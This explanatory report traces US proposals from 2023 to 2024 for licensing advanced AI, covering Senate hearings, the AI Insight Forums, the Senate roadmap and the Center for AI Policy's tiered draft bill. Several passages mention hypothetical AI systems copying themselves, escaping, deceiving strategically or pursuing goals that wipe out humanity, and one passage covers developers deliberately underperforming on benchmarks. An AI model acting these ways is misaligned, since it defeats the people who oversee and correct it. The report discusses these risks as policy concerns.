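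Smith supported licensing more firmly than anyone else that day. He called it "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but not sufficient for every problem, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He compared it to requiring a licence to drive. He wanted existing agencies to keep their approval powers, such as the FDA's over drugs, rather than hand them to the new body. Every agency that enforces the law would therefore have to learn how to assess AI.

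In his written testimony, Smith divided AI into three layers with different rules:

- **Applications:** existing law would do most of the work. A bank that may not discriminate against mortgage applicants may not do so with AI either.
- **Models:** most need no new legislation, because they do a single job such as translating text. Only developers of a small class of highly capable models would need a licence. They might have to tell the authority before large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities and have outside experts test the model before release.
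- **Data centres:** the operators of those that run highly capable models would need their own licence, with rules on cybersecurity, physical security and knowing who their customers are.

The data centre licence was Smith's addition to the framework. It would let the authority act even if a developer ignored the rules, because the developer would still need a data centre to run its model. It could also help Microsoft, which sells data centre computing and could afford the security requirements more easily than a small rival. Smith said he did not want licences to be so hard to get that only a few big companies could have them, and noted that Congress would need to consider the effect on open-source models.

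Hawley spent much of his time questioning Smith about children. He wanted Microsoft to raise the minimum age for its Bing chatbot, which he said was 13, and reminded Smith that the chatbot had urged a journalist to leave his wife. Smith would not commit to a new age. He said he was not asking for trust, because "that's why you have a licensing obligation". Hawley replied that there was no such obligation yet.

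### Ossoff's questions on scope

Ossoff had asked Altman in May to define what a law should regulate, and in September he pressed Smith and Dally on the same problem. He asked Smith whether a licence should apply to the most powerful models at any given moment or to every model above a fixed level. A fixed level would cover more developers over time, because better methods would let more of them build a model as good as GPT-4. Licensing only the most powerful models would cover just a few companies each year, but older models would no longer need a licence even if they were still dangerous.

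Smith said people in industry, government and universities were still trying to answer that question. He asked the senators to imagine that GPT-4 could do 10,000 things well. Such models were expensive, so there would be only a few to regulate. Then he imagined an academic building a cheap open-source model that could do only four things well but could help someone create a new virus. This model would fall into a gap in the framework because it is not general-purpose, its developer is not a company, and people might not learn of its high-risk use until it was too late.

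Ossoff then asked whether companies would need the licence to train a model, sell access to it or deploy it. Smith said they would need it mostly to deploy the model, although developers might also have to tell the authority when a training run began and ended. Ossoff asked who would hold the licence if Microsoft put a GPT model into its Office software. Smith said it would be more a matter of licensing the model before its developer offered it to Microsoft. He compared this to Boeing, which needs federal certification for a new aircraft before United Airlines can fly it.

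Smith was therefore describing approval for each advanced model, while the framework's text describes licences for companies. Nobody at the hearing pointed out this difference, which would have determined whether the new body could stop one dangerous release by a company that otherwise followed the rules.

Dally preferred to base regulation on how a model is used. He told Ossoff that a model that chooses a medical procedure can do serious harm, while one that controls a building's temperature might waste some power. He thought the government could regulate the use and deployment of models but would struggle to regulate their creation, because developers could train them in another country. He wrote in his prepared testimony that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements", but when he spoke, he said only that they "could be", where necessary.

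Dally's position supports licensing facial recognition but gives little support to licensing GPT-4 itself. It also conflicts with another part of his written testimony, where he warned that frontier models might have unexpected capabilities that are hard to detect. If they do, a regulator who looks only at the intended use could miss the main danger. When Dally dismissed uncontrollable artificial general intelligence as science fiction, Blumenthal replied that "science fiction has a way of coming true". Dally also said people could stay in control by keeping a human between a model and any serious harm.

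Ossoff also doubted that the government could enforce any of this on small models. Someone could copy a dangerous one to an offline computer, and finding it might require intolerable surveillance of the internet. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, shared his concern and said there were limits to what the authorities would know. Smith pointed to the rules requiring banks to know their customers, which he said had done a lot of good without being perfect.

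### Hartzog's half measures

In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hartzog (2023) described much of AI policy so far as "half measures", including audits, assessments, certifications, transparency, work to reduce bias and ethical principles. He considered these necessary but not sufficient, because companies could turn them into box-checking exercises while continuing the business practices that caused the harm, and lawmakers might believe they had solved the problem.

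He did not criticise the licensing clause directly, and he praised the framework for using many different tools. But his argument applies quite well to the clause, because a licence that depends on having four programmes is easy to reduce to paperwork, especially if the regulator checks only that the programmes exist.

Hartzog wanted Congress to hold developers responsible for harmful design choices, much as product liability law does for defective goods. He also proposed duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality towards the people whose data and trust companies rely on. He favoured banning the most dangerous uses, including emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public spaces. He would have prohibited some of the facial recognition that the senators proposed to license. Licensing a product means accepting it under the right conditions, but Hartzog thought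 lawmakers should first ask whether some AI systems should exist at all.

Blumenthal and Smith agreed that half measures were not enough. Hirono said she was not sure what avoiding half measures meant for a technology that anybody could use for almost anything. Hartzog returned to the question later in the hearing and said the key point was that half measures do not disrupt the business model and financial incentives behind the problem.

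Kennedy doubted that the Senate was ready for a comprehensive bill. He said most senators knew little about AI beyond its potential to make life better or worse, and were not close to writing a bill "that looks like somebody designed it on purpose". He expected small steps, and suggested starting with his own bill with Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, which would give people a right to know when AI had generated something and who owned the system. Hawley also took a small step that day, joining Klobuchar and two other senators in introducing a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections, one of the harms on the framework's list. Blumenthal wanted a full bill by the end of the year, but none appeared. He and Hawley introduced a different AI bill in 2025.

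## What came out of the Senate AI Insight Forums?

The AI Insight Forums produced more than a hundred written statements and, in May 2024, a policy roadmap, but no licensing proposal. Several participants asked the Senate to require companies to get approval before training or releasing advanced models, but the four senators who ran the forums did not adopt the idea. The forums also did not define which AI models a law should cover.

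### Schumer's plan

Schumer announced the SAFE Innovation Framework in June 2023. SAFE stands for four of his goals: security (protecting national security and jobs), accountability (making developers answer for harms such as bias and misinformation), foundations (keeping AI consistent with democratic values) and explainability (getting companies to explain how their systems reach their answers). The fifth goal was innovation, which he later divided into "transformative" innovation, which would produce things like new medicines, and "sustainable" innovation, which would produce the safeguards.

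The forums were supposed to help turn these goals into rules. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a technology changing this quickly. The organisers, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, also wrote in their roadmap that AI did not fit within the jurisdiction of any one committee, and that they wanted people who rarely met to argue with each other in front of senators.

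Schumer ran the forums with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They arranged three briefings for senators over the summer, one of them classified, and then held nine forums on six days.

| Date in 2023 | Theme | Participants listed in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Inaugural forum | 31 |
| 24 October | Supporting US innovation in AI | 21 |
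| 1 November | AI and the workforce | 15 |
| 1 November | High-impact uses of AI | 16 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
| 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks | 17 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 |

The organisers invited AI developers, companies that use AI, chip makers, academics, unions and civil rights groups. The mix varied widely between forums. Miller counted 13 union representatives among the 127 people who attended the first seven forums, and described the national security forum as perhaps the least balanced, with two civil society groups and one union among 21 guests.

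Some senators objected to holding the forums behind closed doors. Warren complained that technology billionaires were being allowed to lobby Congress in private, and Hawley, who had published his licensing framework with Blumenthal less than a week earlier, refused to attend the first forum. The organisers replied that privacy let experts challenge each other candidly, that the forums added to public hearings without replacing them, and that every senator could attend. They also put written statements from the later forums online. This met only part of the complaint, because the public still could not find out what participants said in the room or how the senators responded.

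### The first forum, 13 September

The first forum had the most famous guests. Altman, Smith, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Bill Gates sat with union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers. More than 60 senators came. Schumer told the guests in his opening remarks that the senators' job was to listen and learn, and that committees would then "lead the way" (*Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*).

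Schumer then asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand, he told reporters outside (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). He took this to mean that Congress had to act. He also argued that voluntary commitments would not be enough, since some companies would ignore them and drag the others down.

The show of hands reveals very little about the guests' views on licensing, because they could all agree that government had a role while disagreeing completely about what it was. Smith had backed licensing before Blumenthal's subcommittee the previous day, while Arvind Krishna, another guest, ran IBM, which preferred rules on particular uses of AI. Zuckerberg's company published the Llama models for anyone to download, and Clément Delangue's company, Hugging Face, ran a website where developers shared such models, so a licence for releasing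 them would have affected both men directly.

Schumer did not name a regulatory mechanism afterwards. He spoke of guardrails against bias, job losses and "doomsday scenarios", and of one participant's call for $32 billion in public funding for innovation. The roadmap links to no written statements from that day, so the public has only what participants chose to say later.

### Tegmark's licence, 24 October

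The second forum was mostly about funding. Everyone there agreed that the government should spend at least as much on AI research as a national commission had recommended: $8 billion in fiscal year 2024 and $32 billion a year from 2026. The guests included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr, the economist Tyler Cowen, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models. According to the working group's summary, participants also warned against regulatory roadblocks that could harm competition.

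Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, arrived with a full licensing plan. He was president of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that had published the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, divided AI into three groups:

- **Narrow systems**, built for one task or field. They would need a licence before deployment if developers meant them for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure.
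- **Controllable general-purpose systems**, which are about as capable as the brightest people and may surpass them in some fields. Highly capable ones would all need a licence before deployment.
- **Uncontrollable systems**, which far exceed people at almost every intellectual task. Nobody should get a licence even to develop one until there were adequate protocols for keeping it in check.

The developer would have to prove that its system was suitable for release. Independent auditors would review the developer's safety and security procedures before training and the system's risks before deployment. The licence could restrict publication of the model's parameters. The developer would keep reporting problems after release, as drug companies do.

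Tegmark used computing power only for a registration requirement, separate from licensing. Anyone who bought or rented a large amount of AI hardware, or carried out a large training run, would have to register with the government. He gave no figure for "large". His licensing categories had no numerical thresholds either, and the boundary between the second and third would have been hard to apply before training.

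He argued that regulation would protect innovation, and cited the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 as a warning. After the accident, he wrote, the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years. Better checks on materials, operations and training could probably have prevented the accident. But the plant already had a federal licence, so the example supports his demand for thorough audits better than it supports licensing.

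Tegmark also thought lawmakers were moving too slowly on existential risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*.

### The "doomsday" forum, 6 December

The eighth forum dealt most directly with the dangers that licensing was meant to prevent. Its title that day was "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", which the roadmap later shortened to "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". Far fewer senators came; by Miller's count, only Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla joined the four hosts for any of it.

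In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) set aside the first hour for risks and the second for solutions, and asked what guardrails, "if any", should prevent long-term harm. He began by giving each participant 30 seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", their probabilities that artificial general intelligence would turn out disastrously or well. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, put his p(doom) in the double digits. Russell rejected the question, arguing that people could still decide the outcome, unlike the weather.

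Russell told Miller that several participants had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who ran the investment firm AI Fund, made a similar accusation against non-profits, writing that they had a financial incentive to create "phantoms" and then raise money to fight them.

The written statements are more useful, because participants had to set out their positions before the meeting. Each participant had up to five pages, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023).

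### Bengio, Bourgon and Russell on prior approval

Bengio had asked for licences in July, and in December he gave more detail on what developers should have to prove. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) proposed that the government should be able to stop the development or deployment of advanced models, and should authorise potentially dangerous ones only after the developer had shown with scientific evidence that they were safe enough. The developer would need this evidence before both "full training" and deployment. A regulator would also be able to switch off systems that later proved unsafe.

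He compared this to drug approval. If officials had to find the fault themselves, developers could leave safety research to the government. Making developers prove safety would give them a commercial reason to do the research.

Bengio supported using training compute to decide in advance which models needed closer attention. The most capable systems of 2023 had all required very extensive training, so regulators could be fairly confident that models trained with little compute needed less control. He did not suggest a FLOP figure and, like Altman, expected the threshold to change over time.

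He also wanted a regulator rather than a company's chief executive to decide whether a powerful model could become open source. He noted that researchers had removed the safety protections from Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) called for a new federal office that could license frontier AI development, with requirements that increased with the risk. He thought that present systems did not threaten human survival, but that smarter-than-human ones would probably lead to extinction if developers built them before learning how to control them. He also said Congress could set up a registry recording where advanced AI chips were, who owned them and what they were for. In the longer run, he wanted countries to confine frontier hardware to a limited number of monitored data centres, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces.

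Bourgon suggested a simpler measure until the licensing office existed. Companies would have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute, which the Department of Commerce had just announced. The institute could halt development if the results revealed a national security emergency. He also pointed out a possible gap in Biden's executive order, which required companies to report test results but did not clearly require them to run tests. A reporting duty alone could discourage testing, because a company that ran no tests would have nothing to report.

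In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) asked developers to show regulators that their systems were safe before releasing them. He admitted that "safe" was too vague for a legal requirement, so he proposed starting with proof that a system would not do certain clearly unacceptable things. A system must not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information relevant to national security, or defame real people. If a system crossed one of these "red lines", regulators would remove it from the market and could fine its provider.

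In July, Russell had emphasised recalls after a violation. His December proposal would add a test before release, regardless of how much compute the developer had used. The same rule would cover open-source systems, which would have to register each copy of themselves and contain code that let a regulator shut them down. That seems hard to put into practice, since anyone who downloads a model can change its software. Russell himself wrote that users could easily strip the safety training out of open models. Applied strictly, his rule might have stopped developers from publishing open models at all.

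### Could a developer prove safety before training?

In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Jared Kaplan (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, described research relevant to Bengio's proposal but did not call for licensing. He presented the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, as a "prototype" for later regulation. The policy assigned models to AI Safety Levels according to their potential to cause a catastrophe, loosely following the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Each higher level required stricter precautions. If Anthropic could not meet them in time, it would have to pause training more powerful models.

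Kaplan's threshold depended on dangerous capabilities, like the one Altman had preferred in May. The main difference from licensing was that Anthropic would apply the policy itself and would not need anyone's permission to continue. Kaplan's statement was more cautious about legislation than Amodei's July request for mandatory tests.

He also explained why evidence of safety might be hard to get in advance. Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and he expected researchers would need large models to produce convincing evidence of danger. Bengio, however, wanted evidence of safety before a developer fully trained such a model. Anthropic was trying to address this problem by deliberately training harmful tendencies into small, weak models and measuring how those tendencies changed with size. If the method worked, a developer could show a regulator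 the trend before a large training run. If it did not, Bengio's rule would probably have blocked the largest runs, which he might have considered the right result.

### Ng's case against licensing

Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, opposed both licensing and compute thresholds. He distinguished AI technology from its applications and compared a model to an electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a two-horsepower one, but either could go into a faulty medical device or an armed drone, so governments regulate devices and weapons rather than motors. He thought the size of a model's training run was a poor measure of risk, because small models can also give bad medical advice or produce disinformation.

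He argued that some large companies were exaggerating the dangers of AI to get licensing or burdensome reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Attendees told Miller that those in the room quickly rejected this theory of regulatory capture.

Ng did want regulation, with duties that depended on two things:

- **The application:** software in a medical device can kill someone, while a chat system may spread false information.
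- **Its reach:** a company whose chatbot has 100 million users should be more open about its effects than a research project with 100.

Ng mainly wanted transparency from companies that already had that many users, whereas Marcus had used the same figure in May to argue for outside review before a wide release. Ng thought large platforms should give government agencies, academics and journalists enough information to spot problems, and that they could afford the compliance costs better than a start-up could.

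The motor comparison works well if the danger comes from what people do with AI. Bengio and Bourgon worried that AI systems might pursue harmful goals even if nobody chose a harmful application, which Ng did not think was a realistic danger. If that can happen, a rule on medical devices or weapons may come too late, and the regulator needs a way to act on the model itself.

He tried to show why with a calculation for the next 100 years. He put the chance that a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity at less than 0.1%. The chance that other AI systems would fail to notice or stop it was less than 1%, and so was the chance that it would gain the means to kill everyone. Multiplying the three gives

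0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or one in ten million.

Ng described the calculation as an illustration and called some of its assumptions debatable. The result depends heavily on the three guesses. Raising each to 10% gives one in a thousand, 10,000 times higher. Bourgon's double-digit percentage was at least a million times higher than Ng's result, although the two were not estimating exactly the same thing. Ng wanted Congress to pay agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to analyze such scenarios properly. That work would help either side, but it could not have settled the question in time for a bill that winter.

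Two other participants shared some of his scepticism. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that alarm about the end of humanity could lead to misguided rules that stifled innovation (Casado 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*). Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared fears about AI to the earlier fear that a particle accelerator would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

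Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, neither backed nor opposed licensing. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would agree on a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), design tests for it, and decide in advance whom to notify if someone built it. AI companies could take part voluntarily. Her proposed alert would come once AGI had arrived, whereas Bengio and Bourgon wanted the government to be able to step in before then.

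### Schumer's closing statement

Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, ended the eighth forum with four points on which he thought everyone could agree:

1. AI had enormous potential, with both immediate and long-term risks.
2. Competition among open-source developers could improve safety, but only if the leading companies took a more open and modular approach.
3. Government had to create and enforce guardrails so that unscrupulous companies did not start a race to the bottom.
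4. Research on alignment, meaning how to make AI do what its developers intend, was key to reducing existential risk, and the federal government should help it happen quickly.

He was firmer than he had been that morning, when he asked which guardrails, if any, were needed. The third and fourth points were close to Bengio's and Russell's concerns. The second was much closer to the view of Ng, who expected open-source AI to be safer because more people could find and fix its flaws. There was little agreement on that point, since Bengio had warned that publishing the most capable models could be catastrophic.

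Schumer did not mention licences, approval before release or a compute threshold. Three participants had asked in writing for some form of prior approval, and Miller listed regulatory bodies and risk thresholds among the subjects the forum discussed. The term "guardrail" could still cover almost any measure, including the transparency rules that Ng supported. Rounds told reporters it was now time for the committees to step in.

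### The roadmap of May 2024

The working group published its roadmap five months later, as a list of recommendations to Senate committees with no legal text. It sets a target of at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation. Its recommendations on restricting advanced models are far more tentative, and mostly use verbs such as "consider", "explore" or "investigate".

The roadmap does not recommend licensing AI developers or models, and it contains no FLOP figure. It mentions computation only as one of the ways people suggested sorting systems by risk, alongside the number of parameters and the type of use. The senators preferred a system that focused on capabilities, protected companies' proprietary information and allowed innovation to continue, and they wanted it updated regularly as research improved.

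This preference resembles Altman's in May, but Altman had named some capabilities that might require a licence. The working group set no capability levels or tiers, and did not say what should happen to a model that proved dangerous. It asked committees to support better testing methods, such as auditing standards and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and to look into interim "proxy metrics" where tests could not measure capabilities directly. The roadmap does not name a proxy metric at that point, though training compute would be an obvious candidate for the reasons Bengio gave.

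The senators encouraged companies to examine their systems in detail before release and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards, but no regulator would enforce this advice. They also asked committees to work out what circumstances would justify requiring an evaluation before deployment. Tegmark, Bengio and Russell had each answered that question in their statements, but the roadmap adopted none of their answers.

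General-purpose models come up mainly in connection with jobs and AGI. The working group noted that experts disagreed about what AGI was and how to tell when a developer had achieved it. It said committees should define AGI, assess how likely and how dangerous it was, and then develop a policy. Omaar had wanted an institute to do the first part of this work, but the senators gave it to committees that already had many other bills to handle.

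The roadmap's strictest idea is in its national security chapter. The senators asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when an AI system is so powerful that the government should treat it as classified, because an adversary who acquired it would pose a grave risk. They pointed to how the Department of Energy handles secret nuclear weapons information. Such a rule could restrict a model more severely than a licence would, but the trigger would be the danger of a foreign government acquiring it, and the roadmap again leaves the threshold to the committees.

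The working group endorsed some existing bills by number, including one to give researchers access to computing resources and another to track the effects of automation on jobs. None of those bills would have created a licence for advanced AI. The roadmap does not mention the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. According to its summary of the eighth forum, participants mostly agreed that more research and collaboration were needed.

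## How did the Center for AI Policy's draft bill work?

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft bill would have sorted AI systems into four tiers by how dangerous they might be. Developers of systems in the lowest tier would have had no duties. Developers of high-concern systems would have needed separate permits from a new federal agency for hardware, training, possession of the model and deployment. The group had started in August 2023 with a single, broad definition of "frontier AI", and moved to tiers after developers objected. In 2025 it revised the bill again to exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion on training.

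### The August 2023 definition

Thomas Larsen, the group's chief executive, wanted the US government to be able to use a "stop button for AI". He believed that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years to avoid a catastrophe. He therefore proposed an authority that would issue licences, monitor computing hardware, and have the power to shut down frontier development in a clear emergency.

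A model counted as frontier AI if it met any one of several criteria, including:

- **Parameters:** more than 70 billion by Larsen's account, or 80 billion by a critic's.
- **Training cost:** one commenter wanted to keep only this criterion and thought $10 million a reasonable level.
- **Test score:** 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, from law to physics.
- **Training data:** more than 1 trillion tokens.

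Larsen set the MMLU threshold just above the 68.9% scored by Llama 2, which he considered the best open-source model at the time. He saw little point in regulating weaker models, since anyone could use Llama 2 instead. He thought it plausible that people could build something dangerous on top of a stronger model. He said that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but he wanted the government's power to refuse a model to begin well before one could.

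Developers who read the proposal online objected most successfully to the token criterion, which covered every Llama model except the two smallest of the first generation. One critic searched the website Hugging Face for "Llama-2", found 3,276 models, and concluded that each would have to undergo government review. Developers have a reason to train small models on a lot of text, because this improves a model without making it more expensive to run. A token criterion can therefore cover a small model and miss a larger, more capable one.

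The other criteria had problems too. A score of 70% on MMLU was about the level of GPT-3.5, which millions of people were already using. The parameter count did not account for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and so need less computing power than their size suggests. Larsen said he would look for a way to exclude sparse models, but worried about added complexity and loopholes.

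Another critic worried about the agency's workload. If it received thousands of applications for harmless models, it could examine them all and become a nuisance that everybody wanted to abolish, or approve them all without review. It might even fail in both ways, blocking some useful models and approving some bad ones.

A commenter more sympathetic to regulation pointed out that any effective threshold would eventually affect many developers. Suppose better algorithms every year double what developers can get from a given amount of computation. After ten years, the gain is 2^10, or about 1,000, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce what once took about 10^27. If models at the old 10^27 level are dangerous, the threshold has to fall to 10^24 by then, when many more companies can afford to reach it. The commenter thought the Center should admit that its proposal would probably affect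 most people working with generative AI within five to ten years.

The Center had been saying that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. After the criticism, it changed the wording to say that the rules would apply to a few large laboratories "and people working with their models". This was more accurate, but the Center was conceding much of the critics' point, because thousands of people were adapting Meta's models.

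In response, Larsen removed the token criterion and planned to recommend tiers, with developers only having to report systems in the lower ones. He said the law would exempt existing open-source models, since nobody could take them back, and that developers of clearly harmless systems could use a fast track. He also explained that the definition set out which models the agency had legal authority over, and that the agency would restrict only some of them. Developers of models that met the definition would still have had to wait for a decision, even if the agency nearly always approved them.

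### Advice to Blumenthal and Hawley, October 2023

The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) welcomed the senators' proposal to license models like GPT-4, but called for specific criteria. To fill gaps in the framework, it proposed a list of thresholds and suggested that a system count as high-risk if it passed any one of them, as in the August definition. The oversight body would adjust the thresholds over time.

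The Center also suggested accounting for improvements in algorithms with "effective compute", a measure Anthropic used in its Responsible Scaling Policy that reflects how much capability a developer gets from each operation. On this measure, a run of 10^24 FLOP with methods twice as efficient as before would count as 2 × 10^24. This is harder to apply than a plain FLOP count, which requires only arithmetic, because someone has to estimate the efficiency gain.

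The Center wanted the licensing body to assess the models themselves, whereas the senators had tied a licence to company programmes. The body would consider how well a developer's safeguards worked, who could access the model, and whether the model could write malware, design biological weapons, copy itself or deceive people strategically.

### The new agency and its tiers

The Center for AI Policy published its tiered bill in March 2024. It presented the bill as matching one part of an action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI, although it did not agree with everything in the 284-page plan. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and favours regulating the most powerful systems, went through the bill section by section in *RTFB* (2024), quoting the main definitions and criticising many of the details.

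The bill would have created the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head would be appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Blumenthal and Hawley had asked for strong conflict-of-interest rules but had not written any. The Center's bill barred senior officials from owning AI-related shares and from lobbying for three years after leaving, and it excluded from these posts anyone who had worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. Mowshowitz worried about the revolving door but thought these restrictions might be too harsh. The agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150% of base salary for many posts.

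The bill defined its tiers partly in words and partly in numbers:

| Tier | Definition | Developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low-concern | No capabilities likely to pose major security risks; initially, less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | None |
| Medium-concern | A small chance of gaining such a capability; initially, at least 10^24 FLOP and not in a higher tier | Register the training plan and test every month |
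| High-concern | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Get permits |
| Extremely high-concern | Left to the agency, which would have 12 months to write a definition | Meet special deployment rules, due within 30 months |

The medium tier was for systems that might turn out stronger or harder to control than their developers expected. The bill listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and fully autonomous artificial agents as examples of the danger. The tier started at 10^24 FLOP, which Mowshowitz thought was too low.

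The high tier would include models near the frontier even if nobody had found a dangerous capability in them, because their risks were "not yet fully understood". Older models with a dangerous capability would also stay in the tier, however far the frontier had moved. Ossoff had asked Smith to choose between these two approaches in September 2023.

For the extreme tier, the agency would have to consider whether a system's architecture was fundamentally safe and whether its developer had mathematical proofs that it was robustly aligned. It would also consider whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate itself, or speed up science enough to threaten national security. Mowshowitz answered no to almost every question for any system powerful enough to be in this tier. He concluded that the clause would in effect ban such systems until somebody found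 better safety techniques, and he supported that. He objected that the bill didn't specify the threshold for the ban, so the agency could set it much too high or much too low.

### How the agency could change the rules

The agency's head would have to review the high-concern thresholds by 1 September each year and correct any that were no longer adequate. Mowshowitz wanted the review to also cover whether each threshold was still necessary, since checking only whether rules are too weak tends to make them stricter.

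In a later online debate, a critic objected that the group had put numbers such as 10^26 FLOP in legislation rather than leaving them to agency rules. The critic argued, for example, that harmless models would pass the threshold as training runs grew. The group replied that its draft gave the head of the agency full power to update the technical thresholds, including the definitions of a high-performance chip and a major hardware cluster. That power addresses the complaint about fixed numbers, but it gives one official a great deal of control.

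Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made that second objection about the rulemaking section of the 2024 bill. He thought it tried to avoid checks from both Congress and the courts. Three of its provisions support him to different degrees:

- **Waiting periods:** major federal rules normally wait 60 days so that Congress can review them. The agency could put a rule into force sooner if it found this necessary to contain a major security risk. Congress could still vote to overturn the rule.
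- **Rejected rules:** after Congress overturns a rule, an agency normally may not issue one that is "substantially the same". The bill would have treated a rule as different if at least one important threshold or consequence changed by 20%.
- **Court review:** a court could not weaken a rule that made a definition or scoring criterion stricter without clear and convincing evidence. The evidence would have to show that weakening the rule posed no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

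The 20% provision is the hardest to defend. If Congress overturned a rule with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the agency could apparently reissue it with a threshold of 1.2 × 10^24, a change that would matter to very few developers. Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson about this provision and wanted to delete it. He found the faster start reasonable because waiting two months could defeat the purpose of an urgent rule. The limit on courts made him uneasy, but he thought its two exceptions left enough room for review.

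The bill also stated that Congress intended to give the agency broad authority to make policy judgments. Its drafters were responding to the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance.

### A developer's route through the system

Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose chatbot with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D formula, the run would take 6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the threshold for the medium tier.

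Before training a system, the company would register a training plan with the agency. The plan would name the people responsible, the maximum amount of compute, the system's purpose and where it would be trained, including any cloud services. It would also include the system's final scores on benchmarks the agency chose. Mowshowitz found this strange, since nobody can know a model's final scores before it is trained. The drafters may have meant predicted scores, or scores to be reported later.

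The company would then test the system every month. If it scored 80% on any of the benchmarks in the definition of a high-concern system, the company would have to stop training and tell the agency. This training run would take about five weeks on 10,000 chips, each performing 10^14 FLOP/s, so the company might test the system only once before training ended.

A developer could also avoid the trigger by deliberately making its model do badly on benchmarks. The bill made this a misdemeanour if the aim was to face less scrutiny. Mowshowitz wanted to make it a felony because he saw it as equivalent to lying on an application.

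Suppose the company's chatbot scores 82% in the first test. It is now a high-concern system, and the company needs permits:

| Permit | What it covers | What the agency would score |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specific collection of hardware | Checks on customers, cybersecurity and protection against physical theft |
| Training | One planned system and its declared features | Predicted capabilities and why they are safe, a compute budget, plans to halt if results differ from predictions, and protection against the model escaping |
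| Model weights | Possession of one set of weights, the trained parameters | Checks on customers, protection against theft, limits on access and the danger of the weights |
| Deployment | One final version for a specific set of users | Evidence of alignment, plans to trace use and shut the system down, and the risk of catastrophic misuse or self-replication |

A company would have to apply again whenever it substantially changed the hardware, the model or the group of users. For example, a company permitted to offer a model to research partners might need a new deployment permit before offering it to the public. Mowshowitz accepted that each stage had its own risks, but he worried that ordinary business would require a stream of applications, and that officials might not be able to approve trivial changes quickly while examining dangerous ones closely.

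He was particularly confused by the training permit, which a developer would have to renew before adding a "feature" that was not in its original application. He asked Google's Gemini chatbot to interpret the clause, and its response suggested that a new button for clearing chat history might count, but making the model faster or more efficient would not. Efficiency gains matter more for safety, so the clause could have covered the wrong changes. A chatbot's reading is weak evidence of what a court would decide, but the drafters could have avoided the question by defining the term.

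### Scoring an application

The agency would score each application and set the standard for approval in its own rules, which it would update at least yearly. It could require outside audits, attempts to break into the developer's systems, limits on compute, watermarks or liability insurance. If it left out any precaution on the bill's list, it would have to explain why.

To get a training permit, the chatbot company would need to describe the most capable version of the system it intended to build, explain why that would be safe, and provide a theory predicting how the system's abilities would develop. The general scoring factors included the company's "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", so a company that had recently failed to predict its own model's abilities would presumably score poorly on that factor.

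Mowshowitz liked the questions but disliked the points system. A company could spend heavily on a model, try to get as many points as possible and still not know whether it would be allowed to release it. He wanted more of the items to be fixed requirements that applicants could read in advance. He also objected to letting the agency consider an applicant's reputation and its willingness to carry out its plans. An official could use those factors to favour established companies or to refuse somebody the government disliked, and Mowshowitz gave Elon Musk as an example.

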